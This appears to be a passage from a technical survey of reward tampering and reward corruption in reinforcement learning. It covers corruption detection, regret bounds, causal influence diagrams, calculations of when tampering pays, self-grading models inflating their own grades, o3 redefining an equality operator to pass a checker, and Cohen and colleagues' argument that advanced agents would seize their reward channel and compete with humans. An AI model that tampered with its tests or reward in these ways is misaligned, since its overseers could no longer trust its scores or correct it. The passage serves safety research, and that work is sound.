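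The broken assumption removes the guarantee, but it does not explain a result as low as 0.05. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so in the grid with one goal tile they produce the same list, which contains the goal tile and the corrupt tile. An agent that picked between these two tiles with equal probability would average about 0.45 at every threshold. Instead, the average fell from 0.38 to 0.05 as the threshold rose, a drop too large to attribute to chance over 100 runs. The agent in the experiment probably differed from the one in the definition, but Everitt and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. With four goal tiles, the same calculation gives 0.72, which is close to what they found.

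### Detecting corruption as spikes

Quantilisation makes no attempt to find the corrupt states. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, show that an agent can find them if the designer knows how quickly the true reward can change between states. The designer supplies a distance d such that, for any two states x and y,

|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

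If two readings differ by more than this distance, at least one of them must be wrong.

Suppose five rooms lie in a row and the true rewards of neighbouring rooms differ by at most 0.1, so d grows by 0.1 with each room moved. Room 2 is corrupt, and its observed reward is 1.

| Room | True reward | Reading | Readings it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
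| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The algorithm sorts the states by their number of conflicts, highest first, and works down the list. It marks a state as corrupt if that state conflicts with any state not yet marked, and stops at the first state that doesn't. Here it marks room 2, which removes every conflict, so it stops at the next room. A variant ranks states by the total size of their conflicts instead of the number.

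This procedure finds exactly the corrupt states under two further conditions. At least one state must be clean, and every corrupt state must have more conflicts with clean states than any clean state has in total. The second condition puts the corrupt states at the top of the list. The algorithm continues while any corrupt state is unmarked, because that state conflicts with a clean one, and stops once all of them are marked, because no conflicts remain.

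The agent can then replace each marked reading with the lowest value that the clean readings allow. In the example, room 2 must be worth between 0.5 and 0.6, so the agent uses 0.5. Mancuso and colleagues prove that an agent trained on these replacements finds a policy that is optimal under the true rewards, provided that some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state. They also suggest using the gap between the lowest and highest possible values to decide which states to ask a supervisor about, if the agent needs to limit its questions.

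The method would fail in the three-room house. The true rewards of the kitchen and bathroom differ by 0.8, so the designer has to let neighbouring rooms differ by that much. This leaves one conflict, between the bathroom's reading of 0.1 and the shower's reading of 1. Each reading conflicts only with the other, so the algorithm cannot identify which is wrong.

The algorithm also misses corruption that changes gradually from room to room. Suppose all five rooms in the row are worth 0.5, but a radiator in room 3 warms the sensors and the readings become 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. No two readings conflict, so the algorithm marks none as corrupt and the robot settles by the radiator. If rooms 1 to 4 instead read 1 and room 5 still reads 0.5, room 5 conflicts with the other four and each of them conflicts only with room 5. The algorithm then marks the only correct reading as corrupt. Tasks that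 give a reward only on completion cause a different problem, because their true reward is itself a spike.

Mancuso and colleagues tested an online version of spike detection that checks each run as it arrives, which requires the conditions to hold within every run. In two five-by-five grids, the true reward rose from 6 to 10 towards a goal, and corrupt tiles showed a reward of 11 but were worth 6. A standard learning algorithm trained on the observed rewards earned a true return of 48. With spike detection it earned 64, the same as when it trained on the true rewards, but it needed about twice as many episodes. In the second grid, the agent still learned the best policy even though the best route crossed corrupt tiles, which breaks the condition for the optimality proof.

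### Corruption budgets

A larger body of research allows errors anywhere but limits their total. The agent acts over N episodes, and an adversary interferes with what happens in them. The total amount of interference is the *corruption budget*, B. Each episode's reward is at most 1, so no agent can lose more than N in total.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first such guarantee for multi-step reinforcement learning where both rewards and transitions can be corrupted. Here B is the number of corrupted episodes, which the agent does not know. The algorithm runs several learners in parallel, each using data from about half as many episodes as the one before. If 100 episodes are corrupt, a learner that uses one episode in 128 will typically receive at most one or two of them. It learns slowly, but it can correct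 the faster learners by ruling out actions that its data show to be bad.

In their bound, B multiplies √N, the usual growth of regret without corruption. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, put the regret caused by corruption in a separate term, and measured corruption by the size of the changes instead of the number of corrupted episodes. Their algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that term from B² to B, which matches a known lower bound. They run several algorithms together, each designed for a different guess at B, so the agent again does not need to know its value.

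The table compares the three bounds for a million episodes. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem, and it treats the different definitions of B as equivalent.

| Bound | B = 100 | B = 1,000 | B = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues: (1 + B)√N + B² | 111,000 | 2,001,000 | about 10¹² |
| Chen and colleagues: √N + B² | 11,000 | 1,001,000 | about 10¹² |
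| Wei and colleagues: √N + B | 1,100 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |

A bound above 1,000,000 is uninformative, because the agent cannot lose more than that. Only the newest of the three bounds is informative at B = 1,000, and none of them is informative in the last column.

Better algorithms cannot remove the dependence on B. The lower bounds come from *bandits*, problems with a single state in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that with k options and more than kB rounds, an attacker can make any algorithm lose an amount proportional to kB. With ten options, an attacker who can fully corrupt just under a tenth of the rounds can therefore make the agent lose a fixed share of the available reward.

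The damage also depends on whether the adversary decides how to alter each option's reward before the agent picks one (a *weak* adversary) or afterwards (a *strong* adversary). Many bandit algorithms divide each reward by the probability of picking that option, to compensate for options they rarely try. If the agent picks an option 1% of the time, an error of 0.1 moves its estimate by 10, and a strong adversary can save its budget for exactly those rounds. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) avoids this weakness by controlling how far any one observed reward can move an estimate. In its setting, each option has d features, and its reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that may change every round. The regret grows as d√N + dB, which is the best possible up to logarithms. The agent has to know B in advance,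 and no efficient algorithm yet reaches this rate for general sets of options.

### When the agent can corrupt every step

A budget is useful if the corruption comes from outside and eventually becomes rare, as with a limited number of fake ratings. It does not help with the shower. Wei and colleagues measure the corruption in an episode by the largest error over all states and actions, so the shower adds 1 to B in every episode, even if the robot stays in the kitchen. After N episodes B equals N, and the bound √N + B is greater than the most the robot could lose. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, note that the best budget bounds all have this problem when a single state is fully adversarial in every episode.

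Counting only the errors that the agent actually receives still gives no assurance that it will stay away from the shower. A robot that avoids the shower would have a small B and a useful bound, but a robot that goes there in every episode would also satisfy the bound, because B would equal N and the bound would allow it to lose everything.

Learning can succeed even when total corruption grows in proportion to time, if a small enough share of the readings is corrupted. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) let an adversary replace each reward, with probability p below one half, with a false value of any size. If the kitchen is worth 0.9 and a tenth of its readings are 100, the plain average is 10.81. Their algorithm discards the most extreme readings before averaging, and rejects any average outside a range that narrows as data accumulate.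 With more data, its error in estimating the long-run value of actions shrinks to a remainder of order √p, which no algorithm can avoid. This works because most readings of every state and action are genuine, which is not true of the shower, where every reading is false.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) proves a regret bound of the form U + √(UB), where U is the bound without corruption and grows only with the square of log N. Even if B grows in proportion to N, this bound grows little faster than √N, so the regret per episode tends to zero. But the paper calculates regret from the *observed* losses, which may be corrupt. By that measure, a robot that stays in the shower has no regret. Using the true losses can add up to 2B to the regret, because corruption can change the total losses of the agent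 and the comparison policy by up to B each. Anyone applying a budget bound therefore has to check whether its regret is calculated from the observed rewards or, as in Wei and colleagues' work, from the true ones.

Schlisselberg and colleagues limit where the adversary can act instead of giving it a budget. It can change the outcomes of actions arbitrarily, but only at a few fixed steps in each episode. Regret still grows only as √N, but each vulnerable step multiplies their general bound by S√A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With ten states and three actions, that factor is about 17. This protects against unreliable transitions but not false rewards, because regret is measured with the same losses that the agent observes.

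A coding model that can rewrite its tests is in the same position as the shower robot. If it can do so on every attempt, a designer who assumes a budget smaller than the number of attempts is also assuming that the model will usually choose not to tamper.

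## Working out whether an agent gains by tampering

Whether a coding model rewrites its tests depends partly on what it gains by doing so. A designer can first use a causal diagram to check whether the model could raise its observed reward by changing the tests. If it could, the designer can then compare the expected reward from tampering with that from honest work.

### Drawing the diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with marked nodes for the agent's decisions and for what it maximises. To draw one, the designer takes four steps:

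1. Draw a square *decision node* for each choice the agent makes.
2. Draw a diamond-shaped *utility node* for each quantity the agent maximises. For an ordinary learner this is the observed reward R̂, even though the designer cares about R.
3. Draw a round *chance node* for everything else that matters, including the sensor, the tests or anything else the agent might tamper with.
4. Add a solid arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Add a dotted arrow, called an *information link*, to each decision from every variable that the agent knows when it makes that decision.

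The arrows must not form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs a separate node for each step.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that recommends posts. It chooses which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the opinions.

The designer then follows the arrows forwards, looking for a path that starts at a decision, passes through the sensitive variable and ends at a utility node. Here there is one:

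posts → opinions → clicks.

The system may therefore have an incentive to change what the user thinks, perhaps because a more emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions. An older definition would have counted them anyway, because the system would get more clicks if it could set them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises that definition for including events the agent cannot bring about. Requiring the path to start at a decision excludes such events.

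### The incentive criterion

The path is a quick test for what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive*, a reason to influence a variable because doing so raises what the agent maximises. Let U be the agent's total utility and X the sensitive variable. Let U_{X_d} be the utility the agent would get if X alone took the value it has under some decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, given what it knows when it decides,

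E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

under every optimal policy.

Suppose a political post agitates the user. Agitated users click on political posts 60% of the time and calm users 40%, while both click on apolitical posts 30% of the time. The system's best choice is the political post, which has a 60% chance of a click. If the user saw that post but held the opinions they would have had after an apolitical one, they would be calm and the chance would fall to 40%. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the user's opinions. If agitation made no difference to clicks, the chance would be the same in both cases and there would be no such incentive. The political post would still agitate the user, but only as a side effect.

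A diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node (Theorem 18 in the same paper). "Admits" means that the incentive exists for some choice of the probabilities behind the arrows. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so changing X to its value under another decision does not change the utility, whatever the probabilities.

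A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot show that one is present. An arrow means only that one variable *may* depend on another. The path through the user's opinions appears in the diagram even if agitation has no effect on clicks. An agent that already receives the maximum reward in every state has nothing to gain from tampering, however many paths lead through its reward function. The diagram also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger.

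A missing arrow can also lead a designer to rule out an incentive that exists. A designer might omit the arrow from a coding model's decision to its checker because the test files are read-only. But OpenAI's o3 got around its checker without editing a test, by redefining the equality operator. A designer who had omitted that arrow would have wrongly concluded that the model had no incentive to tamper.

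The theorem covers only one decision, but a robot that acts at every step makes many. Everitt and colleagues mention two ways to reduce these to one. The designer can treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision, or can fix the policies for later decisions, which turns those decisions into ordinary chance nodes. A missing path still rules out the incentive, because the proof holds for any later policies the designer fixes.

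Here, however, a path is weaker evidence than before that the agent gains by tampering. Suppose a robot's first action sets a lamp, the robot sees the lamp before its second action, and its reward depends only on the second action. A path runs from the first action through the lamp and the second action to the reward. But a robot that chooses its second action well gets the same reward whatever the lamp shows, so it gains nothing by controlling the lamp.

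In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use a second rule for such cases. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else, as when a robot wipes grease off its lens.

### Rocks and diamonds

The same paper uses a gridworld called *rocks and diamonds*, where the agent pushes objects by walking into them. The true reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The observed reward is

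R̂ = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area).

The settings θ_d and θ_r can each be +1 or −1. Each has its own tile, which the agent can step on to flip the setting. A user stands on another tile and corrects both settings when the agent visits. Both settings start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the setting tiles.

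With one diamond and two rocks, the agent can end up in three situations:

| What the agent does first | θ_d, θ_r | What it puts in the goal area | R̂ per step | R per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | +1, −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user | −1, +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Flips the diamond setting | +1, +1 | All three objects | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward over a long run flips the setting and collects everything.

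In the diagram, let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the positions of the objects after it, and Θ₂ the settings after it. Two paths lead to the next observed reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R̂₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R̂₂

The designers want the agent to earn reward along the first path, by moving objects. The second path is reward-function tampering, whether the agent flips a setting or avoids the user.

For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues change the grid so that the agent sees only four tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens that stays there as the agent moves. Its best plan is to cover all four tiles with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area. Let L₂ be the state of the lens and O₂ what the agent sees. The two paths are now

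A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R̂₂

A₁ → L₂ → O₂ → R̂₂

Both paths pass through the view, O₂, so an incentive to influence the view is not a problem in itself. The agent also changes its view when it pushes a real diamond into the goal area. The tampering shows up in the diagram only if the lens has its own node. A designer who recorded the pictures as part of S₂ would see only the first path, through S₂, which looks harmless.

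A further path, O₂ → A₂ → R̂₃, gives the agent some reason to keep its lens clear, because it uses the same view to choose its next action. The designer needs numerical values to work out which reason is stronger.

### Calculating the gain

Suppose honest work pays an observed reward of 0.6 per step. Tampering takes three unpaid steps to set up and then pays 1 per step. Over H steps, honest work pays 0.6H and tampering pays H − 3, so tampering wins if

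H − 3 > 0.6H, or H > 7.5.

If the run never ends and rewards are discounted by γ per step, honest work is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and tampering is worth γ³/(1 − γ). The agent gains more by tampering if γ³ > 0.6, or γ above about 0.84. Without discounting, an agent with 100 steps left would collect a total reward of 97 by tampering and 60 by working.

The attempt might fail. Let m be the agent's expected average reward per step after the three steps. If m is 0.6 or less, the agent never gains by tampering. Otherwise, it gains if H > 3m/(m − 0.6) or, with discounting, if γ³ > 0.6/m. m depends on what happens after a failure. If someone shuts the agent down, m is the chance of success, p. If the agent can go back to work, m is p + 0.6(1 − p).

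| Chance of success | After a failure | Tampering wins if H is above | or if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 7.5 | 0.84 |
| 80% | Shutdown | 12 | 0.91 |
| 70% | Shutdown | 21 | 0.95 |
| 60% or less | Shutdown | never | never |
| 80% | Back to work | 8.6 | 0.87 |
| 50% | Back to work | 12 | 0.91 |
| 10% | Back to work | 48 | 0.98 |

Making tampering harder therefore achieves little if failed attempts have no consequences. Even with a 10% chance of success, an agent that can return to work gains by trying if it has more than 48 steps.

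Coding models often receive a single reward at the end of an attempt, so steps spent on tampering don't reduce the reward unless the model runs out of time. If honest work passes the tests 60% of the time, any method of tampering that works more often than that and fits within the attempt has a higher expected reward.

### When tampering is possible at once

Without the three initial steps that give no reward, tampering gives a reward of 1 immediately and honest work gives 0.6, so tampering is better for every horizon H and every γ, including γ = 0, when the agent considers only its next reward. Making an agent short-sighted therefore protects only against tampering that takes time to set up.

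Short-sightedness can even encourage tampering if punishment comes late. Suppose each step of tampering gives a reward of 1 but brings a 10% chance of permanent shutdown, while each step of honest work gives 0.6. With discount factor γ, tampering for as long as possible is worth 1/(1 − 0.9γ) and honest work is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). Honest work is worth more only if γ is above about 0.87, so a more short-sighted agent would tamper.

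In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting prove a general result for the immediate case. They use a POMDP whose observed reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the agent's observation. One action, available in every state, always produces an observation worth 1. The actions that do the task produce observations worth at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. Tampering then beats every task action, in every state and for every γ below 1, by at least

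1 − r_task.

With r_task = 0.6 per step, the margin is 0.4, which is what the agent loses by delaying tampering for one step. An agent that never tampers loses 0.4 at every step, for a discounted total of 4 if γ = 0.9.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a similar result about an action called REWIRE, which permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant. Nayebi requires the constant to be more than twice the best genuine reward. The example above does not meet this condition, since 1 is less than twice 0.6, but the agent still gains by tampering. The proof that the agent gains by tampering requires only that the constant exceed the best genuine reward. The factor of two is used in another part of the argument, where the agent passes through a catastrophic state to reach one worth half the constant.

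Whether the agent gains also depends on when the constant reward starts. In Nayebi's proposition, REWIRE replaces all *subsequent* rewards with a constant, but the proof counts the constant from the step when the agent takes the action. If the constant starts one step later and the action itself earns no reward, the constant must exceed the best genuine reward divided by γ. A constant of more than twice the best genuine reward is then sure to be enough only if γ is at least ½.

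Nayebi concludes that no agent maximising a single reward can be fully *corrigible* (open to shutdown and correction) in every environment that contains opportunities to tamper, and proposes several ranked objectives instead. Both theorems assume that tampering is available, always works and yields more reward than any honest action. The designer of a particular system has to check whether it meets these assumptions.

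### Models that grade themselves

A language model that receives its own grade as its reward meets all of these conditions. It can always give itself full marks, without penalty or risk of failure. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in this setting for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. For comparison, they trained models that graded themselves but received their true accuracy as the reward. The prompts were the same in both conditions, so any extra grade inflation must come from using the grade as the reward.

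On summaries, the average self-assigned grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and by 0.55 when it was not. Using the grade as the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the gap. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to overconfidence, but some of it may come from measuring accuracy with ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap in wording with a reference summary. A good summary can use different words and so score low. On film reviews, the grade exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 when it was the reward.

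Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 with external rewards and no self-grading. The theorem predicts that the model will choose the top grade, but not how accurate its answers will be, because a correct answer and nonsense earn the same reward once the grade is 1. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic and still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as additive sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing extra in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that nothing in the training pushed Mistral to lose a skill it already had.

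### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

In these models, the agent had an obvious way to tamper. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for one. Their idealised agent learns its goal from its observations, and it can never separate a message about its goal from what the message refers to.

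Suppose the cleaning robot's reward comes from code that looks at a camera image of the floor. The rewards the robot has received so far are consistent with the reward depending on either the floor or the image. To test these two explanations, the robot tapes a picture of a clean floor over the camera while the real floor is dirty. If the reward depends on the floor, it should be low, and if it depends on the image, it should be high. The reward is high. As long as the code works as described, no experiment can refute the second explanation, because every reward is computed from the image. A robot that accepts this explanation and wants more reward will try to keep the image clean and neglect the floor.

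The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent has to think of the second explanation, which requires it to form hypotheses about the origin of its reward roughly as well as a person could. It has to see that testing the explanations is worthwhile, and it must lose little by doing so. It must not start with a strong bias towards the explanation the designers intended, since an agent that was nearly certain of that explanation would have little reason to test it. The designers cannot create that bias just by sending more rewards through the same camera, because those rewards fit both explanations.

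Cohen and colleagues also conclude that an advanced agent would compete with humans for all the energy on Earth, according to an article about the work in Startup Daily. This requires two further assumptions, that an agent could gain a great deal of power and that an advanced agent would beat people in direct competition. The agent would keep trying to raise the probability that its camera sees a 1 forever, and more energy could always reduce the remaining risk from asteroids or from people who might interfere. The conclusion depends on a very long planning horizon. An agent that planned only eight steps ahead might still tape over its camera, but it would have no use for a fortress that took years to build.

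### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

Everything so far concerns an agent that maximises observed reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that deep reinforcement learning does not generally produce such an agent. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish develops routines for recognising rubbish, seeking it out and putting it away, but it need not come to value the reward signal.

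The way many agents learn supports this. A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely when better-than-expected reward follows it, and it cannot strengthen an action that the agent has never tried. In the break-even example, the first three steps of tampering earn no reward, so an agent that gives up halfway has only lost reward. An agent that picks among five actions at random completes a particular three-step sequence once in 125 attempts, and a ten-step sequence about once in ten million. It also explores less as it gets better at its task. The agent may therefore never learn to tamper, even when tampering is the best policy by a wide margin. In the self-grading experiment, by contrast, a high grade was one step away and the agent learned to get it quickly. For agents that learn this way, the designer can instead ask which actions, among those the agent tries, the update makes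 more likely.

Critics have replied that some agents are designed to plan ahead with a model of their environment and choose the actions with the highest predicted reward. Such an agent could work out a ten-step method of tampering without having tried it.

Another reply is that an agent's deeper motives may not matter. If a policy succeeds at many unfamiliar tasks by working out where reward comes from and pursuing it, then it will tamper whatever its reason for wanting the reward. Turner's defenders can answer that a player who wants to win fairly also scores well on unfamiliar games, and behaves differently from a reward maximiser only when there is a chance to edit the score. This seems right as long as training never offered that chance. If it did, and tampering earned more, training would have selected against the fair player.

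An agent with other goals could still take over its reward channel to stop further training from changing those goals. Turner's objection removes one reason for tampering but does not rule out this one.

Language models have since tampered during and after training, but this doesn't show what they are pursuing. OpenAI's o3 tampered in METR's evaluations without receiving any reward for it, which makes those tests useless whatever the reason. It may have been repeating habits that training had strengthened, as Turner's account would predict, or it may have learned to seek high scores for their own sake.

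### An assistant that shares the human's goal

In the diagrams for rocks and diamonds, the utility is the observed reward. But an agent that maximises the true reward R can also have a reason to interfere with what people see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of CIRL in which the human and the assistant still share a reward function, but each may see only part of the state.

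An action is *observation-interfering* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects on the state and the immediate reward but gave the human a more informative signal. Signal A is less informative than signal B if someone could produce A from B without knowing the state, for example by deleting lines from a log.

Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere with what the user observes. One is that the assistant may know something it can communicate only through its choice of action. Suppose it knows whether a software update is safe but cannot send messages. It can show the user either a full log or a shortened one, so the two could treat a short log as a warning. Whichever log they choose as the warning, the assistant has to shorten the log some of the time, but knowing about the danger may be more useful to the user than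 seeing the missing lines.

This appears to contradict a classic theorem that extra information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by defining interference for whole policies as well as single actions, since the user learns from both which log arrives and what it contains. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies with no interference in this wider sense.

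The assistant may also hide information to find out what the human wants. Suppose a shopper always takes whichever of two soaps is on sale. If the assistant hides the prices, the choice reveals which scent the shopper prefers, which the assistant can use later. The assistant has this reason to hide information when the human chooses by immediate reward. The reason disappears if the human plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences.

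Finally, an assistant can help people by withholding information, because people make mistakes and more information can lead to more of them. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, the S-shaped rule that designers commonly assume in RLHF. In this model, people choose wrongly more often when two options seem close. Suppose option A is better than option B by either 2 points or 6, with equal probability, and β = 1. A person who knows the exact difference picks B 12% of the time when it is 2 and 0.2% of the time when it is 6, for an average loss of 0.13 points. If the assistant hides the exact difference and the person knows only that the average is 4, the person picks B 1.8% of the time and loses an average of 0.07 points.

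In the experimental model used by Emmons and colleagues, an assistant with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere, although interfering destroyed information that the human could have used. They avoid calling this deception. A human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs about the state, though with more uncertainty, but the beliefs of someone who takes the shortened log at face value may be miscalibrated.

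## Choosing an objective that gives no reason to tamper

An agent that maximises observed reward has a reason to tamper whenever tampering yields a net gain in R̂. The designer can instead have it maximise a quantity that tampering does not raise. No single objective solves every problem. An objective that removes the reason to cover a camera may leave the reason to rewrite the reward function, and some objectives that protect the reward function give the agent a reason to avoid correction.

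### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled the extreme form of input tampering. A delusion box replaces every observation o with d(o) before it reaches the agent, and the agent writes the function d as part of its action at each step. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way but maximise different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
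|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Mostly leaves it alone |

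The reward-seeking agent may be unsure whether it has a box. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward it expects from ordinary behaviour if so. Ring and Orseau then make the assumptions least favourable to the box: if there is none, trying to use it earns nothing and ordinary behaviour earns 1. The agent still uses the box if

P > Pr̄ + (1 − P), or P > 1/(2 − r̄).

For r̄ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.71. The goal-seeking agent can need far less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the goal takes ten steps to reach and three to fake, faking it is worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much, so a probability above 1/128 is enough.

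The reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations intact, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations, so they can no longer see the environment.

The knowledge-seeking agent does best by ruling out as many possible environments as it can. Output from the box rules out very little, since the agent wrote the program that produced it. The argument covers an agent that already knows how its environment works, and Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly. But the agent has no reason to prefer a clean floor to a dirty one, so it doesn't help someone who wants a clean kitchen.

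They also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged, because the box supplies the maximum reward for as long as the original agent remains to program it.

### Utility computed from a model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives an early answer. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of that model. It uses observations as evidence about the world but gets no utility from the observations themselves.

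In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent observes a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the variable's actual next value, and it can overwrite what it observes. If it leaves its observations alone, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average reward of 0.875. If it overwrites them, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. An agent rewarded for matching the value it observes would overwrite its observations every time and average 1.

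The agent keeps its view clear only because it needs the information, so it would lose nothing by covering its camera in a deterministic environment that it has fully learned. Hibbard argues from two examples and does not prove a general result.

The designer also has to define the utility before the agent has learned its model. They can supply a description, such as "the kitchen floor", for the agent to match with something in the model later, but the description may match nothing or several things. The model must be accurate too. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates this with someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

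### Rewards from the history or from beliefs

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's idea alongside a simpler one. Both address the path from the earlier diagram for input tampering,

A₁ → L₂ → O₂ → R̂₂,

where the agent's action changes the lens, which changes the view and so the reward.

The simpler idea is a *history-based reward*, which depends on every action and observation so far. Taping over the lens can still affect the reward by changing the observations, but the reward can now also depend on the act of taping. In principle, this is enough whenever some fixed plan reliably does the task, because the function can give reward only for following that plan. In the version of rocks and diamonds with fake diamonds, it would reward the agent for moving one step up, moving one step right, and then stopping.

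A reward function is useful when the designer does not know the plan in advance, since they could program a known plan directly into the agent. The function therefore has to reward success by routes the designer did not foresee and withhold reward for tampering by methods they did not foresee. It gives no protection against reward-function tampering, because the original function no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it.

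A *belief-based reward* depends on B_t, the agent's summary of what its history implies about the current state. This removes the direct arrow from the observation to the reward, but a path through the belief remains (O₂ → B₂ → R̂₂), so the diagram alone cannot rule out tampering. The protection against tampering comes from how the agent updates its beliefs.

Suppose the cleaning robot knows that a floor is dirty. Vacuuming cleans it nine times in ten, and the camera is accurate. An observation-based reward is 1 if the image shows a clean floor, while a belief-based reward is the probability the robot assigns to the floor being clean.

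| What the robot does | Expected observation-based reward | Expected belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuums | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tapes a picture of a clean floor over the camera | 1 | 0 |
| Does both | 1 | 0.9 |

The robot can skip the vacuuming with the observation-based reward. The belief-based reward gives it nothing for the picture, because the robot knows that it put the picture there and that the floor behind it is still dirty.

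The last row shows that the belief-based reward does not penalize covering the camera. If the robot looks after vacuuming, its belief becomes 1 or 0 and averages 0.9, which is the same value it keeps if it cannot look. As in Hibbard's example, the reason to keep the camera clear comes from later decisions, since a robot that sees the vacuuming fail can vacuum again.

The 0 in the middle row assumes that the robot's model is right about what taping does. These models typically learn by predicting future observations. If the robot never takes the picture down, a model in which taping cleans the floor predicts every later image just as well as one in which taping hides the dirt. A robot that gives the first model a probability above 0.9 expects more reward from taping than from vacuuming, and its belief-based reward will match that mistaken expectation.

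Later observations that reveal the truth reduce this danger. In the gridworld, an agent that tries to add a fifth fake diamond clears all the fakes from its view, so a model has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what the agent sees next. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function can be designed to give reward only when the history makes it clear that the task is done, which gives the agent a reason to produce such evidence.

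A correct belief doesn't help if the reward function interprets it incorrectly. Suppose the model stores its belief as two numbers, the probability that the floor is clean and the probability that it is dirty, and the reward function returns the first as the reward. If further training swaps their order, a robot that is 90% sure the floor is dirty receives a reward of 0.9. In a neural network, the belief is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and the agent may find lists that the reward function incorrectly scores as success.

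The agent's own actions can also change its model. If the agent plans for such changes, it may have a reason to keep the model as it is, errors included, so that its later actions serve the same objective. Planning as if it will always use its present model removes that reason. The same choice between ways of planning applies to the reward function.

### Keeping to the current reward function

Against reward-function tampering, the designer can have the agent score all its plans with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves, and call it *current-RF optimisation*. At time k the agent maximises

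R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

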